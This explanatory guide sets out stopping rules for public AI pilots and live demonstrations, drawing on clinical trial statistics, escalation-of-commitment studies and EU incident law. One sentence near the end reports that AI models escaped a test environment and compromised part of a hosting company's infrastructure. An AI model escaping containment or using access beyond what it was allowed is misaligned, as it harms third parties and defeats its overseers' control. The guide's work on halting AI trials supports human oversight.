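# Stopping rules set before launch for public AI pilots and live demonstrations

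## What is a stopping rule, and why write it before launch?

A stopping rule states what evidence will halt a trial, who will act on that evidence, and how. The people running the trial write it before the trial begins. Medical researchers have used such rules for decades to protect patients in drug trials, and software companies use automatic versions when they release an update to a small share of their users first. A city, hospital or company needs one too when it tries out an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the public.

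A pilot is a limited, time-bound use of an AI system with members of the public to find out whether that use should continue or expand, such as a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit for twelve weeks. A live demonstration is a single showing of a system to people in person or online, lasting minutes to days, such as a robot at a trade fair or a voice assistant on stage at a product launch. In both cases, the deployer is the organisation that puts the system in front of people, whether or not it built the system.

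An incident is an event in which the system harmed someone or nearly did. Each pilot's plan has to define the word more precisely, because the same fault matters differently in different places. A wrong date is a nuisance if it comes from a museum's chatbot, but it can cost someone a month's rent if it comes from a benefits office's chatbot.

### The seven parts of a rule

Suppose that a city runs the housing benefit chatbot just described. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. A complete stopping rule has seven parts, and the city's might look like this:

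| Part | The city's rule |
|---|---|
| Event or measure | An answer that wrongly tells a resident they do not qualify, or gives a wrong deadline, and that a caseworker confirms as wrong |
| Exposure | Conversations that caseworkers have reviewed: a random 400 a week |
| Threshold | Eight such answers in one week's 400 |
| How often the city checks | Every Friday at noon |
| Action | A pause: the chatbot goes offline within the hour, the web page shows the office's phone number, and caseworkers call the residents whose wrong answers they found |
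| Decision holder | The head of the benefits office or a named deputy, and never the manager of the chatbot project |
| Restart condition | The team has found the cause, and the repaired chatbot makes no more than two such errors on 400 fresh questions |

A real city would calculate its threshold from the error rate it could accept and the number of conversations it could check. The event, exposure and threshold are meaningful only together. Eight wrong answers is an error rate of one in 50 if there were 400 conversations, but one in 5,000 if there were 40,000, so the city has to count conversations as well as incidents. The exposure also has to match how incidents are found. If caseworkers read 400 of the week's 10,000 conversations and the city divides the errors they find by 10,000, the error rate will look 25 times lower than it is.

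The threshold in the table is a rate trigger, which is based on the number of incidents relative to exposure. The city would also want a single-event trigger, which halts the trial after one very serious incident, such as the chatbot showing one resident another resident's file.

The remaining parts of the rule are the checking interval and the action. If the city checks on Fridays, a fault that appears on a Saturday can run for six days before anyone counts it. If that is too long, the checks need to be more frequent. The action needs careful wording because people use "stop" to mean different things. A pause is a temporary halt, a rollback is a return to the previous version, and a withdrawal is a permanent end. A first pilot has no previous version, so for the city a rollback might mean going back to the telephone line that the chatbot replaced. The evidence needed for each action depends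 on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing a sound chatbot loses a few days of service, so fairly thin evidence is enough. Much more is needed for a withdrawal, since a mistake there would lose the whole pilot.

Whichever action the city picks has to leave the system and the people who depended on it in a safe state, meaning that neither is in danger. If the chatbot goes offline while a resident is halfway through an application, the resident is not in a safe state unless a staff member takes over the case.

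By contrast, a city press release that says "We will monitor the pilot closely" contains only a piece of one of the seven parts. The city has promised that somebody will look, but hasn't said what they will look for, in how many conversations, how often, or how bad the results must be to stop the pilot. It also hasn't committed anyone in particular to act, or addressed restarting.

Official documents can also lack a stopping rule. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers government bodies a model scenario in which an agency tests AI for sorting incoming correspondence. The team agrees on success criteria (processing time, accuracy and staff workload) before development begins, but the scenario names no result that would end the trial. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, can be just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier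 Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for its policy on pausing development, because the developer had committed only to an internal review before external deployment. The evaluation calls for an explicit commitment to halt that leaves "as little discretion as is reasonably possible". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader criticism that many approaches to evaluating AI are too abstract to put into practice.

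### The argument for deciding early

Precommitment means fixing a decision in advance so that later pressure cannot easily change it. The argument for it is that the deployer's position changes between the week before launch and, say, the fifth week of the pilot.

Before launch, the city has no results to defend, so the head of the benefits office can think almost entirely about residents when deciding how many wrong refusals in 400 would be too many.

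By week five, the city has paid the supplier and the mayor has been photographed beside the screen. The person who would have to stop the pilot may well be the one who argued for launching it. Continuing requires no announcement, but stopping means admitting in public that something went wrong.

The results are ambiguous. Caseworkers find six wrong refusals one week, three the next, and seven the week after. Figures like these could come from a chatbot with a steady, tolerable error rate or from one that is slowly getting worse. Someone who wants to continue the pilot can, in good faith, conclude that the error rate is steady.

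Incidents also arrive one at a time, and each seems to have its own explanation. One resident phrased the question oddly, and another got an answer from a page that the housing department had forgotten to update. Each explanation may well be true, and each time the team fixes something and feels entitled to continue. But a system that isn't ready would also produce a run of errors that can each be explained. No single incident is clearly enough to justify stopping, so the team may never stop the pilot unless somebody has set a limit on the number of incidents beforehand.

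A pilot can therefore run past the point where its own planners would have ended it, even if everyone involved is honest and careful, and operators rarely stop AI systems that have harmed people. The remedy is to choose the number that will trigger a stop before any of these pressures begin.

### Does commitment really escalate?

Psychologists call the first of these pressures escalation of commitment, in which people stay with, or put more into, a failing course of action because they chose it. The classic evidence is an experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) later repeated its design in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Staw had 240 undergraduates play a financial officer in a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products,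 should receive an extra $10 million, while the others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of financial results, in which the division given the extra money had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, they chose how to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

Among the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves, those who saw it fail gave it 64.8% of the new money, and those who saw it succeed gave it 46.0%, according to Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*. Failure, in other words, bought more support than success. If that held generally, the case for precommitment would hardly need further argument. Later attempts have mostly gone the other way:

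| Share of the $20 million that people gave to their own first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw, 1976 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, first experiment | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

Armstrong and colleagues moved the task to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. Escalation did not appear in five of them. The other two used quarterly instead of annual figures, and neither difference was statistically significant. With quarterly figures, a person can plausibly argue that the investment needs more time, as a pilot team can in week five. They also found that Staw's task was flawed because it gave his students too little information to work out which division promised the better return, so either choice was defensible. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive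 reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the project that was doing well, whoever had chosen it. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022 in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

So there is little evidence left that failure makes people spend more. There is better evidence that people spend more on options they chose themselves. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, 400 Americans gave more to a division they had picked than to one another officer had picked. The averages were $8.4 million against $7.0 million after bad results, and $11.5 million against $9.0 million after good ones. The Polish study found no such difference, so this claim is also open to dispute.

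*The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from a different kind of task. Students had one minute to try to circle a target share of the letter "a" in a passage. After a failure, they divided two more minutes between the old goal and a new one. Students who had set the old goal themselves spent 71% of the two minutes on it, compared with 60% for those who had received it from the experimenters and 51% for those who had taken it over from a predecessor who had failed. Only the difference between 71% and 51% was statistically significant.

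The argument for setting a stopping rule before launch depends only on the claim that the people who launched a pilot judge its results somewhat more kindly than a newcomer would. If so, the decision they make in week five will differ from the one they would have approved beforehand.

The evidence suggests that writing a stopping rule is not enough to correct this. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments that tested five decision aids with senior executives who had to decide whether to abandon a failing product. Neither better information nor having the executives commit at launch to a rule of their own helped much. A predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new decision maker at the moment of choice worked marginally best, but no aid removed the bias completely. In a study of a functioning organisation, *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*,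 Dunegan, Barton and Duchon likewise found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

### What makes a rule binding

The social theorist Jon Elster uses a story from Homer to explain why a rule people make for themselves has so little effect. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to stop their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and bind him tighter if he begs for release. In *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2009) describes returning to this subject, precommitment or "self-binding", after first writing about it in 1979.

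By Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) sets it out, an agent commits herself when she acts to remove at least one option she would otherwise have had later, without adding any new ones. Elster requires this because he doubts that people can choose against their own preferences. In his view, preferring something just means choosing it when it is available. Ulysses therefore has to be tied to the mast, because if he wants to steer for the Sirens when he hears them, he will, whatever he resolved the day before.

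By this test, a stopping rule in a project folder commits nobody, because in week five the city can stop or continue exactly as it could without the rule. The rule starts to bind when the project team can no longer choose to continue, either because software shuts the chatbot off at the eighth confirmed error and the team cannot override it, or because the authority lies with an official outside the team. Seneca described an example of the second method, in which people who cannot hold their wine tell their servants beforehand to take them away from the party. Publishing the rule is weaker, because the city can still continue, although it will have to explain why.

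Elster's test may be too strict. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) reports three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two based on poker, in which participants planned in advance to stop and deliberate at a critical point. The plan alone made them less inclined to continue a failing course, though they were still free to do so. This seems to conflict with the experience of the executives who got little help from their own rules. A promise to think again may be easier to keep than a promise to give up. A city can use both approaches without settling the question, since a fixed Friday review takes little effort and the city can still give the authority to continue to someone outside the team.

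### Unlisted harms and false halts

Nobody can list every harm in advance, but a team can cover more of them by defining incidents by their consequences. "An answer that could cost a resident money" covers faults that no one on the team imagined, while "an answer that uses last year's income limit" covers only one. This still leaves out kinds of harm that nobody thought to watch for. For example, residents might stop phoning the office because they wrongly assume that the chatbot has filed their claim.

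A stopping rule can leave a city worse off than having no rule, even though the city remains free to halt earlier or for other reasons. The people who would have to use that freedom are under the same pressures the rule exists to counter, so the rule doesn't protect against harms it fails to list. People can also treat the listed cases as the only grounds for halting. If the limit is eight wrong refusals, a project manager with seven and a worrying pattern of complaints can point out that the pilot is within its limits, whereas without the rule the manager would have had to argue that the pattern was harmless.

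The reply is stronger if the city adds two sentences to the rule. The first says that a count below the threshold is not a reason to continue. The second says that if a caseworker reports a serious harm the plan does not list, the city pauses the chatbot until the decision holder explains in writing why it may resume. The decision holder still has to use judgment, but the pilot no longer continues by default.

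The second objection is that a fixed rule may stop a pilot that should continue. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is a fair question, because Ulysses might have learned something since he gave his orders. Suppose caseworkers confirm eight wrong refusals on Friday, and all eight trace back to a single outdated page that the housing department corrected on Thursday. The rule would take down the chatbot even though it now works. This is a false halt, meaning a halt of a system whose true incident rate is acceptable.

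This objection concerns an unnecessary stop, so calling the rule a minimum doesn't answer it. Letting the project team waive the rule for a good reason would answer it but defeat the rule, because the team will say "we found the cause and fixed it" every week, usually sincerely. A better answer is a mild action combined with a restart condition, so that the team makes its case while the chatbot is off. If the cause really was one page, the chatbot will pass its 400 test questions early the next week, and residents will have had to phone the office for only a few days.

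Pausing the system works where a pause does little harm. It is much harder to justify when people depend on the system from hour to hour, as with one that sorts emergency calls, because switching it off can itself hurt someone. The deployer then needs a different action, perhaps handing the calls to staff on standby, and has to hire those staff before launch.

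## How do clinical trials decide when to stop?

The city in the example checks its chatbot every Friday for twelve weeks, and each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for a real fault. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s. In the trials they usually work on, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either a new treatment or a comparison, which is standard care or a placebo (a dummy treatment), and compare the two groups several times before the trial ends. They want to stop early if the treatment is clearly saving lives or causing deaths, but not because of a coincidence.

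### Why repeated looks mislead

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A drug that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of appearing to do something if researchers look at the results once, at the end. Each interim look, taken before the trial is complete, increases the risk of a false result. If researchers stop at the first significant result, they never collect the later data that might have corrected it.

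Repeatedly testing trial data at the 5% level quickly raises the chance of a false finding. According to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, the chance is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks at the data, 14.2% with five, and 19.3% with ten. With unlimited looks, a false finding would eventually be certain.

In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. About 40% of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29. This difference was statistically significant, though it had not been one patient per group earlier. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but because the groups were larger, the difference in success rates had shrunk from 11 percentage points to 4.5 and was no longer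 significant.

Repeated checks are a bigger problem for the city than for these trials. The percentages above assume that each look includes all the data so far, which makes successive results similar. The city counts only the latest week's 400 conversations, so each Friday is a separate test. A sound chatbot with a 5% chance of failing on any given Friday would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in twelve weeks.

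The simplest fix is to require stronger evidence at every look. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that researchers who look ten times can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% each time, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also wanted researchers to set the number and timing of the looks in the trial protocol beforehand.

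### Three boundaries and one result

A stopping boundary is a threshold, set in advance, that the accumulating evidence must cross for the trial to stop. Statisticians usually express it as a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance. If the data are analyzed only once, a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

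Suppose that researchers plan to enrol 1,000 patients and to look after every 200. At the third look, 60 of the 300 patients on placebo have died, compared with 35 of the 300 on the drug. The difference is 8.3 percentage points and its standard error is about 3.0, so the z-score is 2.80. Whether the trial stops depends on the boundary that the researchers chose:

| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 | A score of 2.80 at look 3 |
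|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | Stop |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | Stop |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 | Stop |
| Haybittle–Peto | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.96 | Continue |

If the same score had come at the second look, only Pocock's boundary would have stopped the trial.

Pocock's boundary, from 1977, is the same height at every look. It lets a trial stop early on moderate evidence, though Pocock himself recommends against using it. At the final look, a score of 2.2 is not significant, although it would be in a trial with only one look. Researchers need more patients to make up for that. In a worked example from the University of Washington slides, a trial with four looks needs 195 patients per group under a Pocock-type boundary and 168 under an O'Brien–Fleming type, compared with 165 for a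 trial with no interim looks.

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary (1979) starts very high, at 4.56, and falls with the square root of the look number, to 4.56/√2 at the second look and 4.56/√3 at the third. Equivalently, one can multiply each z-score by the square root of the fraction of the data collected so far and compare the result with 2.04 at every look. A z-score of 2.80 would cross the boundary at the third look, where 2.80 × √0.6 is 2.17, but not at the second, where 2.80 × √0.4 is 1.77. Early results, when the numbers are small and staff may still be learning the protocol, have to be overwhelming to stop the trial, while the threshold at the last look is almost as low as it would be in a trial with only one look.

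The Haybittle–Peto boundary is the oldest and simplest of the three, and researchers can use it whatever the timing of the looks. Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the final look. Researchers could see 2.80 at the fourth look and continue, then see 2.00 at the fifth and declare success on weaker evidence than they had already found unconvincing. The original version also allows the overall error rate to rise slightly above 5%. A later version corrects this by making the final threshold a little stricter for each additional interim look.

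The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial stops early. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke, with a planned enrolment of 690 patients. At the first of three interim looks, with 174 patients, the p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed) was 0.004. This was below the boundary of 0.0125 that the investigators had set for that look, so they stopped the trial and reported that the procedure worked. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required a p-value below about 0.00003, and the trial would have continued.

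### Alpha spending

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries both require a fixed number of equally spaced looks, which real trials rarely manage. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed a more flexible method. They treated the acceptable risk of a false finding, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget. The researchers decide in advance how much of the budget they may have spent by each stage, and calculate the threshold when a look actually takes place. The most popular spending plan, for a budget of 2.5% in one direction, is

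α*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Here t is the fraction of the planned information that has come in, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In a trial that measures survival, information means deaths, not patients. The University of Washington slides work through a trial that expects 200 deaths:

| Deaths so far | Fraction of the total | Risk spent so far | Threshold (z-score) |
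|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.29 | 0.003% | 4.00 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.97 |

Each threshold takes the earlier looks into account. For instance, 2.81 is set so that a useless drug has a 0.25% chance of crossing the line at either the 58th or the 110th death. A score of 2.80 at the 110th death would fall just short. The same score stopped the invented trial under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, but this look comes slightly earlier, so its threshold is higher.

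The method lets researchers move or add interim looks at the data, but only for reasons unrelated to the results. If they add a look because the results so far look interesting, the calculation is no longer valid.

### Stopping for harm or for futility

Researchers need evidence strong enough to persuade other doctors before they stop a trial for benefit, but to stop for harm they need only enough to show that giving the treatment to the next patient is no longer justified. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) therefore recommend a looser boundary for harm than for benefit when a trial compares a new therapy with an established one. They give the example of MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol for heart failure. Its boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors at every interim look, while its boundary for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3, because doctors had feared that this class of drug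 might hurt such patients.

The protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, set an even wider gap between the thresholds for benefit and harm. At the first interim analysis, stopping for benefit required a z-score of 4.33, but stopping for harm required only 2.37 because, the investigators explained, they weren't trying to prove harm definitively. For harm they used a Pocock-type boundary, which makes it easier to stop early. This is useful in a safety check, although it is a drawback when testing for benefit.

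A looser boundary produces more false halts, and early signs of harm sometimes vanish. DeMets and colleagues recall ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, in which deaths were at first higher with the drug by two standard deviations. The monitors let the trial continue, and among 16,000 patients the drug cut deaths by 15%. Even so, DeMets and colleagues think that trials use formally unequal boundaries less often than they should.

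Researchers may also stop a trial that is unlikely to show anything. Some futility rules use conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Ciolino and colleagues put the usual cut-off at 10% to 20%. Other futility rules set a p-value threshold for each look, as the SHINE trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke did. Its investigators planned for 1,400 patients and stopped after enrolling 1,151, when 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group had recovered well. A pilot can waste people's time without harming anyone, so the city might use a futility rule too. It could end the pilot in week six if the chatbot had resolved too few enquiries to still meet its target.

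The result of a futility check also depends on the spending plan. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed trial of treatments for the blood cancer myeloma and found that, at the second look, the trial would have continued under an O'Brien–Fleming plan but stopped for futility under a Pocock plan.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats in June 1987. Such heartbeats predict sudden death, and three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed them, so doctors widely expected the drugs to save lives. Some thought it was unethical to withhold them. The investigators proposed a statistical test for benefit only. The trial's data monitoring committee, which was independent of the sponsor, reviewed interim results and advised whether to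 continue. It made the test stricter and added an equal boundary for harm.

In September 1988 the committee saw its first results, with the two groups labelled only by letters. Three of the 576 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of the 571 in the other. The z-score was 3.43, beyond the boundary of 3.22 that the committee's spending plan would have set for that point. The committee took no action because it judged 22 events too few.

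That decision is harder to criticize in light of a later check, which DeMets and Friedman describe in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Staff searched the clinics for events that nobody had yet reported, and the September count became 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. The drugs were killing people, but a halt in September would have relied on evidence that weakened when staff checked it.

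By late January 1989 the trial's coordinating centre could see that the gap had widened. The committee held a conference call on 2 March and asked for checks on the treatment codes and for the search of the clinics. When it met on 16 and 17 April, the score was 3.22, above the boundary of 2.97. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives combined counts for encainide and flecainide, with 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs, compared with 22 among 725 on placebo. The committee recommended dropping both drugs from the trial when only about 16% of the events the investigators expected had occurred.

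NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, but the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that these figures include eight patients whom doctors resuscitated. Without them, there were 56 deaths on the drugs and 25 on placebo.

The committee had set the harm boundary to use half its allowance for error at a steady rate and keep the other half for the end. Under the O'Brien–Fleming-type plan described above, the threshold in April 1989 would have been about 5.5, and the score of 3.22 would have fallen well short of it.

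The trial continued with moricizine under a new design. Until then, every patient had spent an initial period on active drugs while doctors looked for one that worked, so nobody could tell whether more patients died in that period than would have died without the drugs. In the new design, some patients took a placebo for the first two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly in those two weeks, and the committee ended the trial.

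All three drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, as doctors had intended when they prescribed them. A pilot team that tracks only how fast a chatbot answers, or how satisfied its users are, could make the same mistake.

### First-in-human trials

Boundaries of this kind need results from hundreds of people. In a first-in-human trial, researchers give a drug to people for the first time, usually to a few healthy volunteers at once, and don't know which harms to expect. A city that puts a new AI system in front of residents is closer to this situation than to a large trial.

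In March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two a placebo (Goodyear 2006, *Learning from the TGN1412 trial*). Within 90 minutes all six men given the drug were having a severe inflammatory reaction, and within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill (*Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial of the anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody*). Animal studies had not predicted the reaction (St. Clair, *The calm after the cytokine storm*).

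*Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* (Mayor, 2006) reported that the British regulator's preliminary investigation blamed the drug, not the way the trial was run. A later inquiry concluded that staff should have dosed the volunteers one at a time and observed each for a period before dosing the next, according to *Northwick trial tragedy* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2007). The reaction appeared within 90 minutes, so a two-hour wait after the first man would probably have spared the other five.

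The second disaster happened in Rennes, France, in January 2016, when the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a treatment for pain and mood disorders, for the Portuguese firm Bial. BioWorld's *Six hospitalized in Bial clinical trial in France; ANSM launches investigation* reported that 90 of a planned 128 volunteers had enrolled since the previous July. The daily dose had risen from 20 mg to 50 mg, and the first serious reaction came on the fifth day at the new dose, according to Scrip's *French Trial Tragedy*.

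That volunteer went into hospital on 10 January. The next day the laboratory gave the drug to other volunteers. An official inquiry found that the laboratory had not kept itself sufficiently informed about the first volunteer's condition, according to the health minister's summary, quoted in Medical Xpress' *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016). Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016) reports that the two companies did not notify the authorities until 14 January. In all, six volunteers went to hospital. One died and four suffered brain damage, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016).

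The French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, concluded that the trial's protocol had broken no regulation or recommendation then in force. The failure came after one volunteer was hospitalized, when staff gave the next doses without first finding out enough about why.

### The European rules of 2017

The European Medicines Agency published guidance on such trials in 2007, the year after TGN1412, and adopted a revision eighteen months after Rennes. The revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) mostly uses the word "should", so researchers can depart from it if they justify doing so.

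The agency expects sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug before the rest of the group. If the trial has a placebo, a second volunteer may receive it at the same time. Staff then observe them for a period that depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how much remains uncertain, and review the results before dosing the others. They hold another review before moving to the next group. They may extend this review if new information appears, but shortening it before raising the dose requires a formal amendment to the protocol.

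The protocol should also contain unambiguous stopping rules that end dosing immediately, and it should specify whether each stop is temporary or final. For healthy volunteers, the minimum triggers are:

- one serious reaction in one person
- severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group

"Serious" refers to consequences, such as a hospital stay, and "severe" to intensity, so a severe headache is usually not serious. Under the guideline, the reaction counts if the drug was "at least possibly" the cause, so another explanation prevents a halt only if it rules the drug out. This wording addresses the problem, also a risk in AI pilots, that each incident seems to have its own innocent explanation.

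After a temporary stop, researchers may restart the trial without a formal amendment only if their review finds that the situation meets conditions they wrote down beforehand. They should also tell the other participants about serious reactions before giving them another dose.

### What carries over to AI pilots

The boundaries also work for software when a deployer can assign people at random. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* applies Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries to online experiments that compare versions of a product. The city could do the same by randomly sending half of the people with enquiries to the chatbot and half to the telephone line.

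Many pilots have no such control group. Ciolino and colleagues note that trials without one can judge harm against historical rates, but warn that those rates may have changed for other reasons. If the government alters the income limits halfway through the city's pilot, caseworkers on the telephone might make more mistakes too. A city that compares the chatbot only with last year's telephone records would blame the chatbot for all of the increase. The early deaths in CAST show why a control group matters, because nobody could interpret them until some patients took a placebo.

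Drug trials also depend on the treatment staying the same. Under the European guideline, researchers need a formal amendment for any change that falls outside criteria they set in advance. An AI supplier may replace the underlying model mid-pilot, and the project team may rewrite the chatbot's instructions every week in response to incidents. Conversations from before the change were then with a system that no longer exists. If the city keeps the old incidents in its count, it may halt a chatbot for faults the team has repaired, but if it resets the count after every update, a chatbot updated weekly may never reach the limit. The city could keep two counts, one since the last update and one since launch, with a threshold for each, and list in advance the changes the team may make without fresh approval.

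Trial statisticians treat their stopping boundaries as advice. The CAST committee called its harm boundary "advisory", and Ciolino and colleagues say that interim rules should generally not be binding. That discretion is safer in a trial than in most pilots because people independent of the sponsor exercise it. Medical researchers also have to account for that discretion afterwards, because *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the reporting standard for randomised trials, asks them to explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

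Sentinel dosing needs the most adjustment. TGN1412 harmed all six men who received it, so giving it to one volunteer would have been enough to reveal the danger. AI faults are usually rarer and depend on what the user asks. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 500, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 100 conversations will contain one. The first stage of a pilot therefore has to include far more than one person, and staff need to read the system's answers. The wait before the next stage has to be long enough for the harm to appear. At Rennes the first serious reaction took five days to appear, and a resident who is given a wrong deadline may not discover the mistake for weeks.

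Fixed dates are also a poor way to schedule interim looks. The CAST committee planned to meet twice a year, which was tolerable while patients joined gradually, but a public chatbot can hold thousands of conversations on its first afternoon. Alpha spending measures progress in information instead of weeks, so the city could look after every 400 reviewed conversations, however quickly they arrive. The standard version still requires a planned total, which an open-ended pilot lacks. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores spending plans that follow a geometric series. A deployer might spend an alpha of 2.5% at the first look, 1.25% at the second, and half the previous amount at each later look, so the total would never exceed 5%.

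More frequent reviews cannot protect people who use the system after a fault appears but before the next review. The city can limit how many people this affects by capping daily conversations and raising the cap only after staff have reviewed the previous batch.

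## Which incidents should halt a pilot, and how many?

A daily cap limits how many residents a fault can affect before the next review. Reviewers still need to know which incidents to count and how many to allow before halting the pilot.

### Single events and rates

The city in the example halts its pilot if the rate of wrong answers passes a set limit, or if files leak even once. To decide which kind of trigger a harm needs, a deployer can ask how many times it would accept that harm from a system it planned to keep.

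A chatbot pilot should allow for some ordinary wrong answers. Caseworkers on the telephone make mistakes too, so one wrong answer is almost no evidence that the chatbot is worse than they are. But a single leaked file should halt the pilot. A sound system should practically never leak one, so a leak strongly suggests that something is broken, and the same fault could expose every other resident. Some other events should also halt the pilot the first time they happen because nobody can undo them, such as the chatbot telling a suicidal resident to ring back on Monday or cancelling a claim it had no authority to touch.

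Under the European guideline for first-in-human trials, dosing stops after one serious reaction or two severe ones. A city could likewise pause its chatbot when the same answer causes a second resident to miss a deadline.

### What the law counts

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a ready-made definition that a deployer might want to borrow. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, an incident or malfunction is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

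- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains which incidents providers of high-risk AI systems should report. Indirect harm counts, such as when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan. A hospital stay counts as serious harm to health. The Commission wants breaches of fundamental rights reported only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale.

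The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses a wider definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts any injury to health, including psychological harm, and treats financial loss as harm to property. It reserves "serious AI incident" for a smaller set of events that closely matches the EU's list. The OECD kept the wider definition when it drew up a standard reporting form with 29 criteria, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

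Suppose the chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline and she loses a month's housing benefit. This is an AI incident under the OECD definition, but probably not a serious incident under the EU's. One resident's loss is not a large-scale breach of rights. Under the EU's draft guidance, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, which hardly fits a missed payment. The guidance also mentions effects on people's livelihoods, so whether the loss counts as serious is arguable. A city that used the EU definition to decide when to halt a pilot could let it continue even if this happened every week.

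The EU definition of a serious incident determines when providers must notify a regulator. They have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident is a widespread infringement or has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These deadlines suit reporting, but a pilot that waited that long to halt could expose thousands more people.

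The definition is also unsettled in practice. The Commission had still not published its final guidance in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The rules on which systems count as high-risk now apply from December 2027 for uses such as access to essential services, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law's other reporting duty, for the most capable general-purpose models, does not reliably cover large events either. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

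Under the draft guidance, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident, for example by updating the software or changing the logs. This rule is worth copying into any pilot plan because a pilot team's instinct is to repair the fault within the hour. If the team does so without first saving the conversations and the chatbot's settings, nobody can check afterwards whether the repair addressed the real cause.

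### Grading harm as doctors do

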